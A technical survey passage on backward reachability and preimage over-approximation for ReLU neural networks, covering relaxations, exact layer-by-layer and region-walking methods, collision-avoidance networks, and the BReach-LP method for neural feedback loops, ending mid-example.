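# Backward reachability and preimage over-approximation for neural networks

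## The reverse question, and why preimages are harder to bound than images

Neural network verification means proving statements about what a trained network can output. Most methods start from a set of inputs and bound the outputs that the network produces from them. Preimage analysis instead starts from a set of outputs, usually ones that an engineer wants to avoid, and bounds the set of inputs that lead to them. When the network steers a moving system, the same task is called backward reachability. For a drone, this could mean bounding the positions and speeds from which it will hit an obstacle.

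Most of the networks studied are feed-forward ReLU networks. A feed-forward network passes a vector through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector and applies an activation function to each entry. ReLU is the activation function max(0, z), which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. The last layer usually has no activation function. Each entry of a layer is a neuron, and the number z that enters its ReLU is its pre-activation. The neuron is on when z is positive and off otherwise. The activation pattern is the set of neurons that are on. For all inputs that share a pattern, each ReLU either always copies its input or always outputs zero, so the network reduces to a single linear formula.

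*Learning to Split* (Swisa and Katz, 2025) uses a network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs and two hidden neurons, and it computes f(x₁, x₂) = −ReLU(2x₁) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 1. Suppose outputs of −0.5 or less are unsafe. The forward question is whether every input in that box gives a safe output. It doesn't, because (0.3, 0.7) gives −0.6, and a verifier can stop once it finds this one point. The reverse question is which inputs are unsafe. Working through the activation patterns shows that they are exactly the inputs in the box with x₁ ≥ 0.25 and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.5, about 36% of the box.

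That second answer has practical uses. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) point out that a yes-or-no verifier cannot rank two networks that both fail, but they can be ranked by their share of unsafe inputs. A map of the unsafe region also lets a safety mechanism block the network's action when an input falls inside that region.

### Preimages and the two ways to approximate them

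Let f be the network, X the input domain (the set of inputs under consideration, usually a box), and Y a set of outputs. The image of X is the set of outputs f(x) with x in X. The preimage of Y is the set of x in X with f(x) in Y. Y is usually the set of outputs that satisfy finitely many linear inequalities, called the output constraint. For an image classifier, these might require the score for "cat" to be at least as high as every other score.

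Computing exact preimages is practical only for small networks, so most methods compute either an over-approximation, which provably contains the whole preimage, or an under-approximation, which provably lies within it. If Y is the unsafe set, every input outside an over-approximation is safe, while an input inside it may be safe or unsafe. Every input in an under-approximation leads to Y, but inputs outside it may or may not.

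Whether to use an over- or under-approximation depends on what Y stands for. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Katz and colleagues, 2022) notes that an under-approximation cannot certify safety, because it may miss states that reach the obstacle. It is useful when Y is a goal, such as a landing pad, because every state in the under-approximation will reach it. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) observes that over-approximations are enough for forward analysis, while backward analysis typically needs both kinds. Some methods compute both in one run. *BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) encloses the preimage between an inner and an outer set, leaving only the states between the two sets undecided.

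A loose over-approximation is still valid, but it is less useful because it flags safe inputs along with unsafe ones. The entire domain X, for example, is a valid but useless over-approximation of every preimage. Looseness is usually measured by the approximation ratio, which is the volume of the over-approximation divided by the volume of the true preimage. A ratio of 1 is exact, and larger ratios are looser. Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, estimate both volumes from a million sampled inputs, so the ratios they report are estimates even though the containment is proved.

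A function of one input can show most of what can go wrong. The function f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals |x|. On the domain [−3, 3], the preimage of Y = [1, 2] consists of two intervals, [−2, −1] and [1, 2], with a total length of 2. The smallest single interval that contains both is [−2, 2], which has length 4, so the approximation ratio is 2. No method that returns one interval can do better. Splitting the domain at 0 and enclosing the preimage in each half gives [−2, −1] and [1, 2], and their union is exactly the preimage.

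Preimages can also be unbounded. A single ReLU outputs 0 for every x ≤ 0, so the preimage of {0} is an entire half-line. Forets and Schilling (2023) state in *The inverse problem for neural networks* that, in general, the preimage of even a single output value under a ReLU network is a union of unbounded regions, which makes enclosing it in a box pointless. This is why the definition above includes a domain X. In control problems, Rober and colleagues restrict X to states that the system could really be in, which excludes initial speeds above a vehicle's top speed.

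### Tools borrowed from forward verification

**Pre-activation bounds** are proved limits l ≤ z ≤ u on the value that enters a neuron's ReLU, valid for every input in the domain. The method that takes the least computation is interval arithmetic, which starts with the range of each input and works out, layer by layer, the smallest and largest value that each weighted sum could take. It doesn't account for different neurons depending on the same inputs. In the |x| example, both neurons have outputs between 0 and 3, so interval arithmetic puts the sum between 0 and 6, although f never exceeds 3 on this domain. When l and u have the same sign, the ReLU is linear on the domain. When l is negative and u is positive, the neuron is called unstable, and these neurons make verification difficult.

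**The triangle relaxation** replaces an unstable ReLU by linear inequalities. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, writes three of them for the output a of a neuron with pre-activation z:

a ≥ 0,  a ≥ z,  a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Together they enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The graph of the ReLU between l and u consists of two line segments joining these corners, so no smaller convex region contains it. Gokavarapu (2025) gives this argument in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*. The triangle has area |l|·u/2, so doubling both bounds quadruples the area. Using the smallest convex region for each neuron may still not give good bounds for a whole network. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) cites a finding by Salman and colleagues that bounds built from these triangles have an inherent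 limit on their quality, however well one solves the resulting problem.

Verifiers translate a network into optimization problems called **linear and mixed-integer programs**. A linear program minimizes a linear expression subject to linear inequalities and can be solved in polynomial time. A mixed-integer program also has variables restricted to integers, and all known algorithms for solving it take exponential time in the worst case. To encode a ReLU, a verifier keeps the constraints a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z and adds a ≤ uδ and a ≤ z − l(1 − δ), where δ is either 0 or 1. These constraints force a = 0 when δ = 0 and a = z when δ = 1. Gokavarapu proves that this encoding is exact and that letting δ take any value from 0 to 1 gives the triangle relaxation.

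Kotha and colleagues use these programs to compare the two problems. The forward problem minimizes c·f(x) over a given set of inputs, where the vector c is a direction in output space. The reverse problem minimizes c·x over all x in X with f(x) in Y, where c is a direction in input space. If the minimum is m, the whole preimage satisfies c·x ≥ m. The bounds from several directions together define a polytope, a bounded region with finitely many flat sides, that contains the preimage. A number below the true minimum is also a valid bound and only moves that side outwards, so a linear program can replace the mixed-integer one. For |x|, minimizing and maximizing x gives −2 and 2, and the linear program with triangles gives the same two numbers.

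When the relaxation is too loose, **branch and bound** divides the problem, bounds each part, discards the parts that the bounds settle, and divides the rest again. It can divide the input domain (input splitting) or separate the inputs that turn a neuron on from those that turn it off (neuron splitting). The order of the splits matters a great deal. In Swisa and Katz's network, if the first neuron is off, then x₁ ≤ 0, which forces the second neuron off too, so the output is 0 and the whole case is safe. Splitting on the second neuron first leaves the first one undecided in both halves.

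To compute a preimage, the same procedure must record which regions map into Y instead of stopping at the first unsafe point. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) describe this use in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* and warn that the number of splits can grow exponentially. Each split also has a different aim. A forward verifier splits to improve the bound at the worst input, whereas *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) chooses splits by how much volume they remove from an over-approximation or add to an under-approximation.

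### A warning about the word "backward"

Many of the fastest forward verifiers belong to the CROWN family, whose methods are said to propagate bounds backward. "Backward" refers to the order of substitution and has little to do with preimages, since these methods still assume an input set and bound the outputs. Such a method starts with the formula for the output, replaces each ReLU in the last hidden layer with its linear bounds, substitutes the formula for the layer before, and continues until only the inputs remain. The result is a pair of linear functions that bound f(x) from below and above for all x in the input set. *BaB-prob* (2025) describes the procedure in these terms. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) lists "backward mode" alongside a forward mode and interval propagation as alternative ways of bounding the same outputs.

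Preimage methods reuse these formulas. If a·x + b is an upper bound on f(x) over the whole domain, then every input with f(x) ≥ 1 must satisfy the linear condition a·x + b ≥ 1. But this condition may not exclude any inputs. For |x| on [−3, 3], the upper edges of the two triangles are (x + 3)/2 and (3 − x)/2. They add up to 3, so the condition becomes 3 ≥ 1, which every input satisfies.

### Where the difficulty comes from

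Preimages are harder to bound partly because a network has no inverse. ReLU maps every negative value to zero, and Rober and colleagues add that a layer's weight matrix may be singular, in which case the linear step loses information too. Forets and Schilling give the example of the map −0.46x₁ + 0.32x₂ + 2, which sends a plane to a line, so the preimage of the interval [2, 3] is an infinite band. Checking for such losses is also hard. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) prove in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that deciding whether one ReLU layer always sends different inputs to different outputs is coNP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP.

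Distant inputs can share an output, so a preimage can be split into separate pieces. Forets and Schilling trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to imitate the parabola x²/20 on inputs between −20 and 20. They then computed the exact set of inputs that give outputs between 100 and 105, far outside the training range, and found two intervals, [−80.88, −77.35] and [68.46, 71.48]. (The parabola itself gives roughly ±[44.7, 45.8], so the network extrapolates poorly and asymmetrically.) As in the |x| example, a single interval around both pieces also includes the gap between them, but the overestimate is larger here. The enclosing interval has length 152 and the preimage has total length 6.6, a ratio of about 23. With more input dimensions, the pieces can also join into a single region with dents, which a convex enclosure has to include.

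A network with N ReLU neurons has up to 2^N activation patterns, and each can contribute its own polytope to the preimage. Forets and Schilling give the same exponential bound for the image of a polytope, so the number of pieces does not explain why preimages are harder than images. An exact description of either set can be too long to be practical, and methods that enumerate the linear pieces scale poorly in both directions. Forward verification looks easier because it seldom needs an exact description.

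A network is safe on X precisely when the preimage of the unsafe set is empty, so deciding whether that preimage is empty is the same problem as forward verification. Forets and Schilling use this equivalence to prove that their parabola network never outputs a negative number, by computing the preimage of all outputs y ≤ 0 and showing that it is empty. Deciding whether an unsafe input exists is NP-complete, and Froese and colleagues show that forward verification stays coNP-hard even for two layers and a single output.

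The reverse question adds, among other things, the task of describing a set that is not empty. Marzari and colleagues (2023) make this task precise by placing the inputs on a fine grid and counting the unsafe ones. Their exact algorithm keeps halving the domain until every part is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. In a two-input example, it finds that 8,951 of 10,201 points (87.7%) are unsafe. They prove that this problem is #P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest solution-counting problems. Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, and researchers generally believe it is much harder.

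Preimage queries are also harder because they cover a larger domain. A typical forward query concerns a small set, such as all images within a slight perturbation of one photograph. The pre-activation bounds over such a set can be narrow, which leaves fewer neurons unstable and makes their triangles smaller. A preimage query has to start from the whole valid domain, because its purpose is to find where the unsafe inputs are. Kotha and colleagues describe the bounds over that domain as "almost vacuous". The larger domain makes the relaxations much looser, but it does not change the worst-case hardness, because the result of Froese and colleagues holds for every input set that contains an open region, however small.

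A network with one hidden layer of three neurons is enough to measure the effect. Let h(x) = ReLU(x) − 2ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2). Its graph is a tent that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and falls back to 0 at x = 2, with zero everywhere else. The preimage of all outputs of at least 0.5 is the single interval [0.5, 1.5]. It is connected and convex, so one interval could describe it perfectly, and any looseness must come from the triangles. On the domain [−10, 10] their upper edges are 0.5(x + 10) for the first neuron and 0.4(x + 10) for the third. At x = −5, where the true output is 0, the relaxed network can therefore output anything up to 4.5, and the relaxation cannot exclude the point. Repeating the calculation for three domains gives:

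| Input domain | Unstable neurons | Interval the relaxation leaves | Approximation ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| [0, 2] | 1 of 3 | [0.5, 1.5] | 1 |
| [−3, 3] | 3 of 3 | [−2.25, 2.63] | 4.9 |
| [−10, 10] | 3 of 3 | [−9.44, 9.55] | 19 |

The network and the output set are the same in all three rows. Kotha and colleagues address the problem by using the output constraint to tighten the pre-activation bounds. Input splitting addresses it by dividing the input range. Cuts at 0 and 2 divide [−10, 10] into three parts. The relaxation proves that the outer two contain no part of the preimage, and the middle one is the case in the first row, where the result is exact. Two cuts take little compute, but this network has only one input. Zhang and colleagues point out that halving a box once along each of its d dimensions produces 2^d smaller boxes, and a small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels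 has 784 dimensions.

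## Exact preimages of small networks, including an aircraft collision-avoidance system

A ReLU network alternates between linear maps and ReLUs. An algorithm that can compute preimages through both can work backward from the output set to the inputs, one layer at a time. Forets and Schilling credit this procedure to Maire, who published it in 1999 for networks with sigmoid activations, approximating the sigmoids with linear pieces. The researchers who took up backward reachability two decades later seem not to have known about Maire's work.

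### Inverting one layer at a time

The linear step computes y = Wx + b. Let the target be the set {y : Gy ≤ g}, where each row of G and g gives one linear inequality. Substituting Wx + b for y gives the preimage, {x : GWx ≤ g − Gb}. The number of inequalities stays the same, and W does not have to be invertible.

The preimage of {y : Gy ≤ g} under the ReLU step has one piece for each of the 2ⁿ activation patterns of a layer with n neurons. Under each pattern, the ReLU multiplies the pre-activations z by a diagonal matrix D, which has a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. The corresponding piece is therefore the set of z that satisfy GDz ≤ g, with zᵢ ≥ 0 for each neuron that is on and zᵢ ≤ 0 for each neuron that is off.

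With two neurons, the four patterns correspond to the four quadrants of the plane. The table gives the pieces for two output sets, one on each side of the line y₁ + y₂ = 1.

| Quadrant | Piece for y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1 | Piece for y₁ + y₂ ≥ 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both on (z₁ ≥ 0, z₂ ≥ 0) | z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1, a triangle | z₁ + z₂ ≥ 1 |
| Only the first on (z₁ ≥ 0, z₂ ≤ 0) | z₁ ≤ 1, a half-infinite strip | z₁ ≥ 1 |
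| Only the second on (z₁ ≤ 0, z₂ ≥ 0) | z₂ ≤ 1, a half-infinite strip | z₂ ≥ 1 |
| Both off (z₁ ≤ 0, z₂ ≤ 0) | the whole quadrant, since 0 ≤ 1 | empty, since 0 ≥ 1 is false |

The four pieces in the middle column together form one convex set, defined by z₁ ≤ 1, z₂ ≤ 1 and z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1. An algorithm that doesn't merge them will carry four sets back to the previous layer, where each can split again.

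The pieces in the last column form a non-convex set. The points (1, −3) and (−3, 1) both belong to it, but their midpoint (−1, −1) does not, because it turns both neurons off and gives y₁ + y₂ = 0. Within the box from −3 to 3 in each direction, the preimage has area 20.5 and the smallest convex set containing it has area 28, so the approximation ratio is about 1.37. Without the box, the smallest convex set containing the preimage is the entire plane.

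One more linear step gives the preimage of the whole network. In the |x| example of the previous section, the first layer computes z = (x, −x). Substituting this into the last column leaves x ≥ 1 from the second row and x ≤ −1 from the third. The first row now requires x ≥ 0, −x ≥ 0 and 0 ≥ 1, which is impossible, so two of the four pieces are empty. Forets and Schilling also found empty sets in networks with many neurons per layer, where most of the sets were empty. A linear program can detect an empty piece, but the algorithm must generate the piece first.

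### The collision-avoidance networks

ACAS X is a family of systems that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) describe its decision logic as a large numeric table. Matoba and Fleuret (2020) explain in *Exact Preimages of Neural Network Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that evaluating the full logic takes more computing power than certified aircraft hardware has, so engineers train small networks to imitate it.

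Matoba and Fleuret studied a network with three inputs: the two horizontal distances to the other aircraft and the angle between the two flight paths. The network scores five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right, and issues the one with the highest score. The output constraint for an advisory is that its score is at least as high as the other four. Together, the five preimages cover the whole input space, so they show what the network advises for every input.

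Such a map is useful for checking a whole encounter rather than a single decision. Julian and Kochenderfer had divided the state space into cells, used a verifier to find which advisories the network could give in each cell, and followed all the possible consequences step by step. A cell that straddles a boundary between advisories must be treated as giving both, which adds states that the aircraft would never reach. Matoba and Fleuret found that on a grid with 40 divisions per dimension, the network gives different advisories at the corners of 5.1% of the cells. With 200 divisions the share falls to 1.0%, but there are 125 times as many cells. The error also compounds, because extra states at one step lead to more extra states at the next, and an encounter lasts about 40 steps.

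Exact preimages remove this source of error. The algorithm computes the five preimages once. At each step, it intersects the set of reachable states with each preimage, moves each part according to its advisory, and takes the union of the results. Matoba and Fleuret describe this algorithm, but their experiment covers only the preimages.

That experiment uses a very small network. Julian and Kochenderfer needed five layers of 25 neurons to match the table in 97% to 98% of cases. Matoba and Fleuret trained their network to predict the best advisory directly instead of a value for each one, and used the problem's left-right symmetry to halve the training data. With both changes, a single layer of 24 neurons exceeded 97%. For the published preimages they used 16 neurons, with an accuracy of about 96%, and fixed the angle of approach so that only two inputs remained. In a single layer with two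 inputs, each neuron switches on or off along a straight line, and 16 lines divide a plane into at most 137 regions, so nearly all of the 65,536 on/off patterns of 16 neurons are empty.

The result is an encounter plot, which shows the advisory for every position of the other aircraft. Exact preimages include even the small regions that Julian and Kochenderfer could have missed when they drew their plots by evaluating the network on a fine grid. Matoba and Fleuret show why such regions matter with an example from one of the earlier, highly accurate networks, which had islands of "strong right" inside the area for "weak right". A pilot could receive a strong advisory, then a weaker one, then the strong one again while the danger was falling. The grid was fine enough to show those islands, and Matoba and Fleuret report no comparable fault in their own network, but their preimages add certainty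 about where the boundaries lie.

They give no running times but conjecture that computing a preimage takes about as much computation as one exact verification. The later *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* gives figures for a sister system that issues vertical advisories through nine networks, each with one hidden layer of 21 neurons. Its full version (2023) reports that the exact preimage of one advisory consists of 131 polytopes on average. The paper's approximate method took less than 20 seconds per network and was on average 564 times faster than the exact method, so the exact runs averaged at most a little over three hours.

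Matoba and Fleuret show that the formulas also extend to convolutions, max-pooling and residual connections, so a network's size is more of an obstacle than its type.

### Walking from one linear region to the next

Layer-by-layer inversion wastes effort on empty pieces and gives no usable answer until it reaches the input layer. Vincent and Schwager (2020), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, avoid both problems by working in the input space. Their algorithm enumerates the regions on which the network is linear, moving from each region to its neighbours:

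1. Evaluate the network at any starting point and record the activation pattern. The pattern determines the linear formula Cx + d for the output, and each neuron contributes one inequality to the description of the region.
2. Remove the inequalities that don't form a side of the region. The test for each one is a linear program that maximizes its left-hand side subject to all the others. A quick bounding-box check finds about 90% of the redundant inequalities first.
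3. Cross each remaining side by switching the neuron that defines it, which gives the pattern of the neighbouring region. Add that pattern to a list unless it is already there.
4. Repeat until the list is empty.

The third step is more complicated in deeper layers, where a neuron's pre-activation can be exactly zero throughout one region and vary in the next because a neuron that feeds it has just switched on. RPM rechecks these neurons layer by layer each time it crosses into a new region. All other neurons keep their state because their pre-activations are continuous and nonzero at the side the two regions share.

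To obtain the preimage of {y : Gy ≤ g}, RPM applies the linear-layer formula to the whole network inside each region, which adds the inequalities GCx ≤ g − Gd. The tent function from the previous section is a simple example. RPM starts at x = −5, where all three neurons are off and the output is 0, so no point in that region reaches 0.5. Crossing x = 0 turns on the first neuron, which makes the output x and adds [0.5, 1] to the preimage. Crossing x = 1 changes the output to 2 − x and adds [1, 1.5]. Beyond x = 2, the output is 0 again. RPM visits four of the eight patterns and returns exactly [0.5, 1.5], however wide the domain is. On [−10, 10], the triangle relaxation left an interval 19 times as long.

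Vincent and Schwager tested RPM on the networks of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs. The property they checked is that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. A network violates this property if the preimage of "clear of conflict" contains any such input. For two networks that violate the property, RPM found an unsafe region in 0.01 seconds, whereas the fastest competing tool took 0.70 and 1.49 seconds. For two networks that satisfy it, RPM took 20 and 32 seconds, about twice as long as the fastest competitor, because it had to cover every region before stopping.

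Vincent and Schwager computed an exact preimage for a learned model of a damped pendulum and found a fault they had not been looking for. The model has 12 neurons and predicts the angle and angular velocity 0.1 seconds ahead. Chaining 50 copies gives a 600-neuron network that predicts five seconds ahead and has only 2,781 linear regions on the domain tested. Enumerating these regions and computing their images took 87 seconds on a 2013 laptop. Vincent and Schwager then computed all the starting states that end close to rest after 50 steps. Every one had a positive angle, although a real pendulum behaves the same way on both sides.

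In a longer paper under the same main title, Vincent and Schwager (2022) use backward sets to compute regions of attraction, the sets of states that eventually settle at a stable point. They prove that a small region around the point is a safe starting set, then enlarge it by computing preimages step after step. Although single layers lose information, the function computed by the whole network can still be invertible, and a test on the signs of certain determinants in each linear region can prove that it is. When it is invertible, the preimage of a connected set is also connected, so RPM can skip every region that doesn't border a part of the preimage it has already found. For a learned oscillator over ten steps, this reduced the regions explored from 33,946 to 2,735 and the running time from 16 minutes to one minute.

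Their other two examples took much longer:

- **A pendulum with a motor.** The learned model has 217 regions. Combining RPM with an existing control toolbox, they computed the states from which some permitted torque can keep the pendulum within its limits forever. The result has three separate parts made up of 958 polyhedra, and it took ten hours.
- **An aircraft taxiing on a runway.** The aircraft steers by camera images. A single network combines a learned model of the camera view, the controller and the aircraft's motion, and its two inputs are the distance from the centreline and the heading error. RPM took 44 hours to enumerate its 93,298 regions. The map showed two stable points, although a controller meant to hold the centreline should have one. The regions of attraction after 51 backward steps consist of 13,805 polyhedra.

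The number of regions depends heavily on the number of inputs. Vincent and Schwager cite an empirical estimate of roughly Nⁿ regions for N neurons and n inputs. This gives 360,000 for the 600-neuron pendulum network, far above the actual count, and about 2.4 trillion for an ACAS Xu network with 300 neurons and five inputs. A complete map of the ACAS Xu network is infeasible even if the estimate is a thousand times too high. RPM could check the safety property only because that property concerns a small part of the input space.

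### Storing all the pieces in one formula

A hybrid zonotope avoids listing the pieces by describing their union in a single formula. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, use this representation, which in simplified notation is the set of all points

c + Pξ + Qβ,  where Aξ + Bβ = d.

Each entry of ξ can take any value from −1 to 1, while each entry of β is either −1 or 1. The vectors c and d and the matrices P, Q, A and B are fixed. Each value of β gives one polytope, so k binary variables can describe up to 2ᵏ polytopes. For example, the preimage of [1, 2] under |x| is the set of points 1.5β + 0.5ξ, where β and ξ have one entry each. Setting β = 1 gives the interval [1, 2], and β = −1 gives [−2, −1].

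To form a backward set, the method first builds a set of pairs, each containing a starting state and the state reached from it after t steps. It carries the domain forward through the network while keeping the starting state attached. Each linear layer transforms the matrices. Each ReLU adds its graph, which is one line segment if the neuron is stable and two if it is unstable. One binary variable selects between the two segments, as δ does in the mixed-integer encoding. The backward reachable set consists of the starting states whose paired state lies in the target. Imposing the target adds a few rows and columns to the matrices without splitting any piece.

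The size of the formula therefore grows in proportion to the number of unstable neurons, while the number of polytopes it describes can double with each one. A network with 100 unstable neurons needs 100 binary variables to describe up to 10³⁰ polytopes. This saves storage, but checking whether the backward set contains a possible starting state still requires solving a mixed-integer program.

Zhang and Xu extended the method in March 2026 to recurrent networks, which keep a hidden state from one time step to the next. In their setting, one recurrent network models the physical system and another controls it. Each hidden layer receives the current output of the layer before it and its own output from the previous step. Both inputs depend on the same starting state, so treating their sets of possible values as independent would admit pairs that never occur together. Zhang and Xu rule those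 pairs out by keeping the variables that the two sets share. Unlike earlier methods, theirs doesn't unroll the recurrent network into one large feed-forward network, but the binary variables still accumulate because a neuron can be unstable at every time step.

To control this growth, the method sets a fixed limit on the number of binary variables. It scores every unstable neuron in every layer by the area of its triangle relaxation, |l|·u/2, then keeps the highest-scoring neurons exact, up to the limit, and replaces the rest with their triangle relaxations. For example, a neuron with bounds −3 and 2 scores 3 and takes priority over one with bounds −1 and 1, which scores 0.5. The result is an over-approximation, which becomes exact if the limit is high enough to cover every unstable neuron. Area is an imperfect measure of a neuron's importance because a neuron with a large triangle may have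 little influence on the output.

By 2026, exact methods had produced complete maps of two-input networks with several hundred neurons. Mapping the collision-avoidance networks, which had three inputs and only 21 neurons, took hours. For a 300-neuron network with five inputs, exact methods could answer a question about a small part of the input space but could not map all of it. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues trained a network with two inputs and 20 neurons so that they could compare their approximations with an exact preimage.

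### The first approximations

*Inverse Abstraction of Neural Networks Using Symbolic Interpolation* (Dathathri, Gao and Murray, 2019) kept the layer-by-layer scheme but replaced each exact preimage with a simpler set that contains it. It uses Craig interpolants, a concept from logic. If two formulas A and B contradict each other, an interpolant is a third formula that follows from A, contradicts B, and uses only the variables that A and B share.

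At each layer, A describes all the values that the layer maps into the set found for the layer above. B lists the values at the same layer for sampled inputs whose outputs lie outside the target. The interpolant therefore contains the whole preimage at that layer and excludes every sample in B. The algorithm separates the two groups with as few flat boundaries as it can, then uses a verifier to check that A implies the result. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the algorithm adds it and tries again. Otherwise, it moves down one layer. The final over-approximation always contains the preimage, but only the samples in B limit how loose it can be.

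In the simplest test, a network with two layers of ten neurons classified points by quadrant. Using 150 samples, the method enclosed the preimage of "third quadrant" in five polytopes. Another test used cart-pole, a standard control task in which a cart moves left or right to balance a pole. The states in which a trained network pushes left fit inside a union of two half-spaces, which the method computed in less than five minutes. In both inequalities defining the half-spaces, the pole's angle has by far the largest coefficient. Dathathri and colleagues replaced the network with a rule based on these inequalities, and the cart still achieved a perfect score, so the rule is accurate enough at least for the states that the cart visits.

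The method is limited by the width of the layers. Dathathri and colleagues timed it on networks with two to four hidden layers of 5 to 20 neurons and found that running time grew almost linearly with depth but exponentially with width. It scales well with depth because it works through one layer at a time. However, the verifier must reason exactly about all the neurons in a layer, and in the worst case it has to consider every activation pattern. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) has since used interpolation more locally. It starts from a single input and uses a proof that the input's classification cannot change to extract a region of inputs with the same class.

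Forets and Schilling simplified the sets much further, to boxes. Their interval version replaces the many pieces that come from inverting an activation with one box around them. On a network with three layers of two neurons each, this was about 100 times faster than the exact algorithm but visibly coarser. Part of the looseness comes from the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small slope instead of setting them to zero. They used it because the preimage of 0 under a ReLU is unbounded. With a slope of 0.01, inverting the leaky ReLU multiplies every negative bound, and any excess in it, by 100.

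The method also requires every layer to have the same size, because a layer with fewer outputs than inputs has unbounded preimages whatever its activation. This rules out the usual classifier, which reduces many inputs to a few scores. In another experiment, Forets and Schilling started from a bounded input domain and passed intervals forward and backward through a small sigmoid network several times. The backward passes used the output constraint to narrow the input ranges, which then gave tighter output bounds than a forward pass alone could.

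## Which states lead to a collision: linear systems with a neural network controller

The boxes of Forets and Schilling were quick to compute but loose, partly because their algorithm still had to invert every layer. *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Everett and How, 2022) also computes boxes, but without inverting the network. It uses the known physics of the system to work out where the system could have been one time step earlier, then runs an ordinary forward verifier over that region. This gave engineers a practical way to determine which states lead to a collision several steps later when a neural network controls the system.

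### Two sets of earlier states

In a neural feedback loop, a neural network controls a physical system step by step. At each step, the network π reads the state x, such as a vehicle's position and velocity, and outputs a control u = π(x), such as an acceleration. The next state is

x′ = Ax + Bu + c,

where the engineer knows the matrices A and B and the vector c. The network is the only nonlinear part. The control must also lie in a set U of admissible values, for instance accelerations between −1 and 1. Vincent and Schwager's pendulum network had a different role, since it predicted the motion of the system itself.

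The target set T, usually a box around an obstacle, contains the states to avoid. The one-step backward reachable set contains every state x for which Ax + Bπ(x) + c lies in T, and the t-step set contains every state from which the system is in T exactly t steps later. If a vehicle starts outside the sets for steps 1 to t, it cannot be in T at any of those steps.

A forward verifier can bound π only over a given region, and its bounds over the entire state space would be too loose to use. Rober and colleagues therefore start with the set of all states from which some admissible control leads to T. They call it the "backreachable set", but this report calls it the "any-control set" to avoid confusion with the backward reachable set. The any-control set contains the backward reachable set because the network's output is one of the admissible controls, and it is easy to bound because it doesn't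 depend on the network. However, it is a poor guide to which states are unsafe, because it includes states from which the vehicle would crash only if the controller steered it into the obstacle.

### One step back with linear programs

The algorithm, BReach-LP, computes a box around the one-step backward reachable set in three steps:

1. For each coordinate xₖ of the state, find its minimum and maximum over all x and u such that Ax + Bu + c is in T and u is in U. The results define a box R around the any-control set.
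2. Run the forward verifier CROWN on the controller over R. This gives two linear functions such that Φx + β ≤ π(x) ≤ Ψx + α for every x in R.
3. Find the minimum and maximum of each coordinate again, now with the verifier's bounds on the control.

The linear program in the third step is

minimize (then maximize) xₖ over x and u

subject to  Ax + Bu + c ∈ T,
Φx + β ≤ u ≤ Ψx + α,
x ∈ R.

A system with n state coordinates needs 2n of these programs. The resulting box is a valid over-approximation because whenever the network takes the system from x into T, x and u = π(x) satisfy every constraint. The box can also contain harmless states, because the constraints allow any control between the two bounds, including controls the network would never give.

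For example, suppose a cart on a line moves from x to x + u each second, with u between −1 and 1, and its controller is π(x) = ½ReLU(x). The cart stands still when x is negative and moves to 1.5x when x is positive. If the obstacle is [−0.5, 0.5], the true backward reachable set is [−0.5, 0.33]. The first step of the algorithm gives R = [−1.5, 1.5]. Over this range, ReLU(x) lies between x and (x + 1.5)/2, so the control lies between x/2 and x/4 + 0.375, and the next position lies between 1.5x and 1.25x + 0.375. This interval overlaps the obstacle only if 1.5x ≤ 0.5 and 1.25x + 0.375 ≥ −0.5. The result is [−0.7, 0.33], with an approximation ratio of 1.24.

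In *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021) had used almost the same steps to find states guaranteed to reach a target. They kept a state only if every control between the two bounds leads to T. For the cart, this gives [−0.33, 0.1], about half of the true set. Loose bounds shrink this under-approximation and can even leave it empty. In one test that divided the target into four cells, the result had clear gaps, which mostly disappeared with finer grids of up to 256 cells. Rober and colleagues needed an over-approximation to certify safety, so they replaced "every control" with "some control". The earlier closed-form solution no longer applied, so they used linear programs instead.

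### An obstacle that forward analysis cannot clear

To go back more than one step, BReach-LP uses the box from each step as the target for the next. Rober and colleagues demonstrated this on a simulated ground robot that has to drive around a square obstacle covering [−1, 1] in both directions. The state x is the robot's position in the plane, the control u is its velocity, and the next position is x + u. They wrote a formula that steers the robot around the obstacle, sampled it at 100,000 positions, and trained a network with two hidden layers of ten neurons to imitate it.

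Forward analysis succeeds when the robot starts in a square of side 1 centred on (−5, 1), because every path passes above the obstacle. When the square is centred on (−5, 0), some paths go above the obstacle and others below it. Forward analysis represents the possible positions at each step as a single box, which must contain both groups and the space between them. The obstacle is in that space, so the analysis cannot certify that the robot is safe.

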